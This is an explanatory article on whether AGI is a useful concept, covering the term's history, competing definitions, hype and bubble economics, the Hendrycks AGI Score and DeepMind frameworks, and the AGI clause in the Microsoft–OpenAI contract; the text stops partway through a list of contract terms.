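# Is AGI a useful concept? How expectations of advanced AI have moved between hype and fear of a bubble

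## What AGI, hype and a bubble mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Several large AI companies are trying to build it, and the term appears in contracts, laws, forecasts and arguments about share prices, often with different meanings. Debates about AGI tend to mix three separate questions: what AI can do, what people expect of it, and what the companies that build it are worth. AI can improve while expectations fall, and a company with a working product can still have overpriced shares.

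### Where the term came from

The goal of general machine intelligence is older than the term AGI. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men and two months to work on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves, and they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. The main obstacle, in their view, was that nobody could yet write programs that took full advantage of existing computers. They used "artificial intelligence" to mean the general kind and did not distinguish it from any other.

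By the 1990s much of the field was working on systems for single tasks. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but was useless for anything beyond similar board games. In the same year Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in place of people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious. The paper was about arms races, and AI researchers seem to have overlooked it.

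The term caught on after it was coined a second time. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI with the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought was too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" by email. Another researcher, Peter Voss, told Intel in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on it together. The term "strong AI" already existed, but it implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and the philosopher John Searle had used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

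Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the new term in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that made other people's research look frivolous, although some of that "narrow" work later helped advance machine intelligence. On either account, the term separated one research program from another, which did not require knowing when AGI would count as achieved. Goertzel conceded from the outset that no real system is ever totally general and that "intelligence" has no clear definition. Gubrud's machines were supposed to run mines, but Mitchell says that common definitions dropped the physical world as robots went on struggling with laundry and doorknobs, until AGI meant roughly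 what a person can do at a computer with an Internet connection.

### Four kinds of definition

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions of AGI in current use. (Language models drafted most of that report for the research organization RAND, and the researchers checked it.) Four broad kinds of definition are enough to follow most disputes.

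A cognitive definition of AGI compares a machine's mental abilities with a person's. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that AGI should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. This definition at least specifies which human the machine has to match. But it relies on tests that psychologists designed for people, and a test of human memory may measure something else in a machine.

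The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI, whose 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person at every step, and "outperform" requires more than parity. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. "Economically valuable" excludes work that has no price. People who borrow the definition often loosen it. For example, Sarma and colleagues, who call their own version similar to the Charter's, accept work "at or above human level" and emphasize task performance instead of autonomy. OpenAI has varied the wording too. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which was online in 2024, uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is closer to a cognitive definition. When Altman (2026) restated the company's mission in *Our principles* in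 April 2026, the mission still included AGI, but he did not define it.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet rejected performance as the measure of intelligence and proposed a definition based on learning. He argues that skill at a task known in advance proves little, because developers can write the solution into the program or supply so much training data that the system has already met something close to every situation. With unlimited data, for example, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one could "solve" any video game, but it would still be helpless outside that game. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks and allowing for how far those tasks differ from what it has seen. Because intelligence in this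 sense is a matter of degree, he thinks it unsound to pursue AGI in an absolute sense; a developer has to pick a range of tasks and a level first. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also starts from adaptation and picks a high level, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

Effect-based definitions depend on how AI changes the world, not on the machine's mind. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that what would count as comparable remains unclear. Forecasters often use a number instead, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which is clearer but can be checked only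 after the growth has happened.

The same system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose that a company trains an AI on billions of records of office work. Without supervision, it keeps accounts, drafts contracts, writes software and answers customers, work that now earns people more than half of all wages, and it does this work better than they do. But it retains nothing from one week to the next. When a government rewrites its tax code, the company has to produce millions of new examples and train the system again, whereas an accountant would read the new rules over a weekend. The system also costs more to run than the staff it could replace, so few firms buy it.

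| Kind of definition | What it measures | Is the imagined system AGI, or transformative? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Match with a person's mental abilities | No: it lacks long-term memory |
| Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | Better performance than people at most paid work | Yes, if "most" refers to wages |
| Learning-based (Chollet) | Efficiency at acquiring new skills | No: its skill comes from masses of data |
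| Effect-based (Karnofsky) | Size of the change in economy and society | No, while few firms use it |

If the system's running cost fell to a tenth, the answer under an effect-based definition might change even though the system's abilities had not. Two people could also agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and found that the result depended on how AGI was defined. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only if AGI meant performance on tasks chosen by the person making the claim. It failed under a psychometric definition and under Chollet's, and it could not be judged under an economic definition without data on how many workers AI could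 replace. One person chose, scored and applied the definitions, and newer systems may change particular verdicts. But the definitions measure different things, so better AI alone will not make them agree.

### What a forecaster, a contract and a regulator need

Disagreement about a concept does not make it useless. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should give up AGI as their goal, but it also notes that people contest the meaning of privacy and fairness too. Whether a definition is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with it.

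A forecaster needs an event that can be checked by a given date. Forecasting platforms therefore write concrete criteria for settling each question. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes their forecast dates earlier, since a narrow, checkable target is easier to reach than the broad idea. The forecaster also has to specify a stage, because a capability may first exist inside one company, then spread into widely used products, and only later show up in productivity or employment. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor.

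A contract needs more than a test for AGI, because somebody has to apply the test. When money or rights depend on the result, the parties gain from opposite verdicts, and each has a reason to interpret "most economically valuable work" in its own favor. Aguilera Briones would have the parties establish who wrote the definition, who profits from a given verdict, who certifies it, who can check the result and who may revise the wording. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the specifics left to case-by-case agreements, but the Charter names nobody to estimate that chance. OpenAI and Microsoft later made AGI a term in a commercial contract, where the verdict affected both companies' rights.

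Regulators have to act before harm occurs, on evidence they can obtain. Systems that fall short of AGI on every definition could still help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology, so a rule that applied only to AGI might take effect too late. Several AI companies instead tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, meaning specific dangerous abilities. Governments could also base rules on the amount of computing used in training, which may be easier to observe. Sarma and colleagues consider this crude, since systems trained with the same amount of computing can differ in ability and developers can aim to stay just below the threshold. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all definitions of AGI is "simply impossible". In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they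 defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### Hype and the effects of expectations

The consulting firm Gartner popularized the best-known picture of how expectations of a new technology change over time, a curve called the hype cycle. Interest climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into a trough of disillusionment, and then recovers more slowly to a plateau where people put the technology to ordinary productive use.

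The case that technologies follow this curve is weak. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that in 2016 Dedehayir and Steinert found the model inaccurate and simplistic, and Alvial Palavicino and Konrad described it as a folk theory. One problem is that expectations have no agreed unit, so an analyst looking back can nearly always find a peak. Some technologies never leave the trough, and enthusiasm for others revives more than once. A curve that has to fit all these cases predicts very little. It therefore can't show that a slump in enthusiasm for AI must lead to a recovery, or a boom to a collapse.

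Sociologists of technology such as Harro van Lente have focused more on the effects of expectations. A confident story about the future gives investors, engineers and officials a common target. Money and talented people move toward it, others follow for fear of missing out, and these resources make the predicted result more likely. Altman, for example, says OpenAI is "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" because it believes in a future of universal prosperity and is building for it. But money alone cannot produce a result that nobody knows how to achieve, and disappointed funders may leave, as they did in the periods known as AI winters.

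Belsunces Gonçalves argues that loosely defined technologies appeal to more kinds of backers and survive disappointment better than narrow ones such as insulin, because promoters can adjust what they are promising. The paper treats AGI as an extreme case and coins the term "deep hype" for promises so large and distant that hardly anyone can check them now. The argument is theoretical, draws on public statements, and comes from an open opponent of the politics of AGI's promoters. It includes no estimate of how much investment followed talk of AGI and how much followed working products. It also applies better to promises to transform civilization than to a forecast with a date and a test.

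### Bubbles

Expectations also enter share prices. Economists usually speak of a bubble when asset prices stand well above what the expected future earnings of those assets can justify. To work out a justified price, an investor adds up all the payments that the owner can expect and discounts each one, because money that arrives later is worth less. In the simplest case, with a payment of *D* next year that grows at a rate *g* forever and a required annual return of *r* (which must be larger than *g*), the justified price is

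*P* = *D* / (*r* − *g*).

At a required return of 8%, long-run growth of 4% a year justifies a price of 25 times next year's payment, and growth of 6% justifies 50 times. Two careful investors with these growth forecasts would therefore disagree by a factor of two on the price, and a new industry has no long record they could use to check their forecasts.

A bubble is hard to identify before it ends because anyone who tests whether a price is too high has to assume a growth rate and a required return, and a surprising result may mean only that the assumptions were wrong. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. Even a crash does not prove there was a bubble, since prices also fall when interest rates rise or a cheaper rival appears. Investors who correctly suspect a bubble may be unable to end it. Those who bet against the shares can run out of money before the price drops, and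 others will knowingly hold an overpriced share if they expect to sell it for more.

Shares in a useful technology can be overpriced. Trains kept running after the British railway mania of the 1840s, and Internet use kept growing after dot-com shares collapsed in 2000. Shareholders do well only if the company keeps enough of the gains, rather than losing them to customers and competitors, and does so soon enough. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. At a required return of 8%, a dollar of profit 20 years away is worth about 21 cents today, and one 40 years away is worth less than 5 cents. Software can spread much faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but a share price depends on how much profit such use eventually brings in,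 and when.

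## Attempts to define AGI so that it can be measured

To decide whether an AI matches a well-educated adult, someone has to choose which abilities to test, set the pass marks and combine the results. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to do this so far. It has 33 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities behind the test. The test gives each AI an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%, where 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%.

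### From human ability tests to an AGI score

The underlying theory, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC), is named after three psychologists. It grew out of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who can repeat long strings of digits are usually also good at repeating lists of words, but no better than average at rotating shapes in their heads, then the two repetition tasks probably draw on a common ability. More than a century of such studies produced a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom and fewer broad ones above them. At the top is a general factor, *g*, because people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others. Nearly all the major individual intelligence tests have followed this scheme since about 2000.

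Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten components from the broad abilities and made each worth 10% of the score. They left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. They also left out specialized job skills, and warn that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. They say an AI that can engineer a pandemic, or one that can do all AI research by itself, might arrive before or after AGI.

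Each component splits into narrower abilities worth a few points each. Science, for example, is worth two points. A model gets both if it earns the top grade in any two of physics, chemistry and biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take. For induction, the examiners use two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the figure that completes a pattern. A model gets no points if it does worse than the median person, one point if it falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two if it is at or above the 90th. The examiners score verbal and visual versions separately, so induction is worth four points.

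To test long-term memory storage, an examiner gives the model a phone number, a 3,000-word story or an invented cipher. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the model has to reproduce the number, explain the plot or encrypt a message in a new session. The session must be new because a model can look back at earlier text within the same session.

The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed exam. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good result on a public benchmark as necessary but not sufficient, and they expect people to grade models by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to game. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders can also reach different totals, so the definition is less operational than a score of exactly 57% suggests.

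The standard is also higher on some tests than on others. A top grade on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better, full marks on Raven's puzzles require the 90th, and the algebra questions include competition problems. But the pass mark on SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, is 80%, which is below the human average of 88.9% that *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives for part of the benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just anyone with a college degree. They report no total for an actual person. Many well-educated adults would probably score below 100%, so a score of 57% does not mean 57% of what a typical graduate can do.

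### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

| Component (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
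| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Answer factual questions without inventing anything | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotate a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from handling images and sound, for which GPT-4 had scored nothing. Reasoning and mathematics contributed another 13. Retrieval did not improve, because both models still hallucinated, meaning they confidently stated falsehoods. To earn the four points for accuracy, a model must answer without searching the Internet and hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of specific factual questions. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30%, according to Khoja and Hiscott.

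Both models scored zero for memory storage because developers froze them after training, so nothing that happened in one session carried over to the next. Users could partly get around this by giving the model long documents at the start of each session or connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strong ability makes up for a missing one, and expect them to fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated context. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott think ordinary engineering can close every gap except memory storage, which they expect to require a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024.

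Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. This prediction is easier to check than most about AGI, although a model could score 95% while earning only half the available points for memory storage.

Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. The following month, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a long list of proposed tests and noted that some of the abilities on it had not been directly evaluated. The 57% therefore describes a model more than a year old.

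A new total might also miss some of the most striking progress since then. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, where the hardest questions are competition problems and undergraduate calculus and probability. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by an internal model, for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof would have earned that model no extra points. A ceiling makes sense in a definition of human-level ability, but the score can now rise mainly where models are weak.

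### How much a zero should count

The AGI Score is an arithmetic mean. With each component expressed as a score *s* out of 100, it is

*A* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀) / 10.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead and takes the tenth root:

*G* = ¹⁰√(*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*₁₀).

The two agree when all the scores are equal, and they differ most when one score is close to zero.

| Component scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
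|---|---|---|
| 90 in all ten | 90 | 90 |
| 90 in nine, 0 in one | 81 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60, 30) | 57 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with 1 for memory storage | 57.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 with 10 for memory storage | 58 | 49 |

Going by the last row, a model whose memory storage score fell from 10 to 0 would drop from 58 to 57 on the arithmetic mean and from 49 to 0 on the geometric mean.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets excellence in one domain make up for a total absence in another. Human abilities depend on each other, and the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole. An assistant that forgets everything overnight can't run a six-month project, however good it is at calculus. Fourati's alternative uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

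*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

At *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values give still more influence to the weakest component, until in the limit nothing else counts. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (The calculation starts from an earlier version of the definition paper, in which GPT-5 had 58%.)

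The objection to the arithmetic mean is a good one, but the stricter means have their own problems. In the table, raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 1 out of 100 lifts its geometric mean from 0 to 39, although a barely detectable memory would hardly make the model more useful. Fourati avoids zeros by replacing them with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean in that paper is 16% rather than 0 only because of this replacement, and a number ten times smaller would have cut the result by about a fifth. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, but these percentages measure different things and could be close by chance.

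Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded that the total could mislead. They give the example of an AI that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which they say would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten component scores alongside the total. The choice of mean affects claims about how close a system is to AGI, such as Khoja and Hiscott's that GPT-5 was "roughly halfway to AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI stays the same under both means, because each reaches 100 only when every component does.

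The score also depends on how the ten components are weighted. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine components shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 51%. If reading and writing counted for 20%, mathematics for another 20%, and the other eight shared the rest equally, it would score 68%. Hendrycks and colleagues defend equal weights on the grounds that they don't know which weights are right. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning are strong predictors of performance on other tests, which might justify a higher weight, but nobody knows whether that holds for AI. They grant that other weights could be reasonable. But equal weights are not quite neutral, because the result also depends on how abilities are divided into components. Three of the ten concern memory, so memory makes up 30% of the score.

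### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's first framework, *Levels of AGI* (2023) by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, rates AI systems on a grid of performance and generality rather than with a single number. Performance has six levels, starting with "No AI". An "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Generality is either narrow or general. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) recounts that the cell closest to what most people mean by AGI is "Competent AGI", which covers systems that perform at the 50th percentile or better on most cognitive tasks.

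The grid avoids some arguments about whether a system has crossed the line into AGI by rating how far it has come. Morris and colleagues classed Deep Blue as a "Virtuoso" narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023, which could attempt almost any task in text but did many of them badly, as "Emerging AGI". But they did not list the "cognitive tasks" or provide a set of tests, so two people could place the same chatbot on different levels and have no agreed way to settle the disagreement.

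*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the company's second framework, is an attempt to supply the tests. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Mathematics and reading, which together make up a fifth of the AGI Score, are not separate faculties here; reading comprehension, for instance, falls under perception.

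Their procedure begins with a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can train on them, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults then takes the same tests under the same conditions. The sample should reflect the population but include only people who have at least finished high school. The AI's result for each faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms. This gives a profile of ten percentages, which are not combined into an overall score.

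On this view, a weakness in one faculty is enough to show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This is equivalent to the strictest of Fourati's family of means, which counts only the lowest score. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would score above the median in all of them. The true share must be higher, since human abilities tend to be correlated, but a system that passed would still be more consistent across faculties than the typical adult.

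Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier measures, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. The second criticism seems fair, given how much the pass marks behind the AGI Score vary. But Burnell and colleagues had no results of their own. The three profiles they published are of imaginary systems, and they found large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in March 2026 in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a hackathon on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, to get outsiders to build the missing tests.

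The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off Internet search when they test memory, to find out what the model itself can store and recall. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a bare model may behave quite differently from the product people use. They acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, the software around it, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent. If the system can look up historical events, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its search skills. They say that the people it is compared with should at least have the same tools.

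Testers using the two frameworks could disagree about memory, the component where GPT-5 did worst. An assistant might, for example, write notes about every conversation to a file and consult them later. A tester who follows Burnell and colleagues would probably credit it with memory, since their framework covers what a system can do and not how it does it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept database lookups as a substitute for integrated memory, so they might give the same assistant few points or none.

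### Whether human tests work on machines

Both frameworks borrow from research on people, so the doubt about carrying human tests over to machines applies to both. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) puts the problem in terms of measurement invariance. Let *X* be a test result, *ξ* the true level of the ability behind it, and *g* the group that the test-taker belongs to. The test is invariant if

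*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*),

where *F* is the distribution of results. In words, test-takers with the same ability should get the same spread of results whichever group they come from. Without this property, comparing a model's score with a person's is not valid.

Tests of human ability can mislead when applied to AI, as with spelling. One sample question for reading and writing is how many times the letter "r" appears in "raspberry". An adult who gets this wrong probably has trouble reading, but a language model can miscount the letters in a word it uses perfectly well, because it receives text in chunks that are often several letters long. GPT-4 got no credit for its knowledge of letters but full marks for writing.

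Raven's puzzles raise a similar doubt about reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles are given as text rather than images. The logic is the same in both versions, so much of the difficulty must lie in seeing the figures. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by scoring the two versions separately. But failures on the visual version still lower the reasoning score, and two of the three reasoning points GPT-5 missed were for induction.

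The deeper worry is that the correlations from which psychologists built the theory may not mean the same thing in AI models. A short test can reveal a broad ability in people because those who can do one task can usually do related ones. Studies that Hendrycks and colleagues cite found that many AI abilities also rise together with the amount of computing used in training, but this may only mean that bigger models are better at most things, not that their abilities are structured like human ones. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, which would suggest a neurological disorder in a person. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the psychological literature on *g*. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, at least in that they took their components from this literature.

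Some of the direct evidence against invariance comes from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Dorner and colleagues gave a standard questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people's answers. This is weak evidence about ability tests, which have right answers and do not ask for self-descriptions. Still, the usual check of internal consistency sometimes gave good results even though the expected structure was missing, so consistent answers do not prove that a test measures what its name suggests.

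Aguilera Briones makes the same distinction about the AGI Score. Standard procedures let different examiners repeat a test in the same way, but they can't establish that a machine's result means what a person's would. The definition also leaves unclear whether a system has to act on its own initiative or can wait for a prompt at every step, which matters a lot to anyone who plans to use it as a worker.

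Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They treat Raven's puzzles as a direct measure of abstract induction rather than a sign of overall intelligence, and they test many abilities separately instead of inferring one from another. This works well when the task itself is what matters, since a system that recalls a client's name after a week has remembered it, whatever the mechanism. It is less reliable when a small task stands in for a large ability. One of their ten reasoning points is for adaptation, and a model can earn it by making fewer than 15 errors in a card-sorting game where the rule changes without warning. A developer could train a model on that game without making it much more adaptable, so they make the point conditional on checks for memorization and suggest rewording questions or using similar ones that the model has not seen.

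Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings by laser. They also say that researchers have yet to show how strength or weakness in each faculty affects an AI's performance in the real world. Until someone does, an employer can't tell from a profile whether a system will do a particular job, so Burnell and colleagues recommend testing it on that job as well.

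## The AGI clause in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

In 2019, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract that made the definition of AGI matter financially. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI had built AGI. Over the next seven years, the companies changed the test for AGI, who would decide whether it had been met, and what would happen then. In April 2026 they dropped the condition, which OpenAI had never invoked.

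### The 2019 contract

Shortly before Microsoft first invested, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit to raise money while limiting investors' returns. According to court documents reported by GeekWire, Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion in exchange for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial license. The license did not cover everything OpenAI might build. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's announcement from that month, which made Microsoft the preferred partner for commercializing "some of our pre-AGI technologies".

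The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short report in The Verge, the agreement defined AGI as a system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", which is almost the same wording as in OpenAI's Charter.

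OpenAI's board decided whether a system met that definition. Fortune (2024) quotes the company's account of its structure, in which "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms do not cover such a system. Reports differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Willison writes that its commercial rights would have become void, whereas Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, writes that Microsoft could have kept using existing models but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

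The clause's public purpose, according to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, was to prevent Microsoft from misusing AGI. The clause also gave OpenAI bargaining power, since its board could cut off the company's largest investor by declaring on its own that AGI had been achieved. That power was limited because Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing, and OpenAI might have lost both before it could replace them if the board declared AGI too early.

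Microsoft's exposure to OpenAI grew every year, and it eventually committed to invest $13 billion. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified in the Musk case that total spending related to OpenAI, including data centers and hosting, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026. GeekWire reports that Wetter estimated direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion through March 2025. Microsoft therefore needed access to OpenAI's future models to earn its money back.

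### The $100 billion profit test

The companies reached another agreement in 2023, the year Microsoft invested a further $10 billion. Its terms stayed secret until The Information, a technology news site, reported them in December 2024. In the passage Willison reproduces, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* explains that this test was added to the older wording about economically valuable work, so a system would have had to meet both.

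The $100 billion figure came from the cap on investors' profits, not from a theory of intelligence. In 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and probably not very constraining. A Microsoft memo from January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire's reporting from the trial. If the two figures describe the same entitlement, Microsoft's own return made up most of the $100 billion. In that case, the test protected Microsoft's investment, because OpenAI could not shut Microsoft out until it was able to pay Microsoft in full. The columnist Matt Levine had joked in 2023 about a similar arrangement, in which a nonprofit board builds superintelligence, writes its investors a check for their capped return and says goodbye.

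The threshold may not have been fixed. A footnote in the same memo showed Microsoft's return rising by 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double it in four years. If the profit test followed the cap, a system that qualified as AGI in 2025 could have fallen far short in 2029 without getting any worse.

The word "ability" also mattered a lot. News reports often shortened the test to $100 billion in actual profit, which an accountant could check. On that reading AGI was a long way off, because OpenAI was losing about $5 billion a year and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Even if it had earned $20 billion a year from then on, it would not have reached the total until the end of 2033. But the reported wording requires only that the systems *could* generate the profits, and OpenAI might have offered a forecast to show that. Any such forecast depends on competitors, prices and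 the cost of electricity as well as on the system, so a system that met the test could have stopped meeting it if another company released a cheap rival.

### The expert panel

By 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, believed that the company was on the verge of being able to declare AGI, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it. Fortune (2025) describes reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration. Neither man seemed to think much of the term. As The Decoder points out, in February 2025 Nadella dismissed the idea of companies awarding themselves AGI milestones, and in August Altman called AGI "not a super useful term".

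Microsoft had a chance to change the terms when OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Since 2019, Microsoft had held the right to approve major changes to OpenAI's structure, and a large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* reports that OpenAI would have lost up to $10 billion if it had missed that deadline.

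Under the new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI still had to make the declaration, so the panel could not take up the question on its own. The announcement included no definition of AGI, no names of the experts and no method for choosing them.

The larger change was to the consequences. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now run through 2032, and they would cover models built after AGI. But several valuable things still depended on AGI:

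- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, which press reports put at 20%, until the panel verified AGI.
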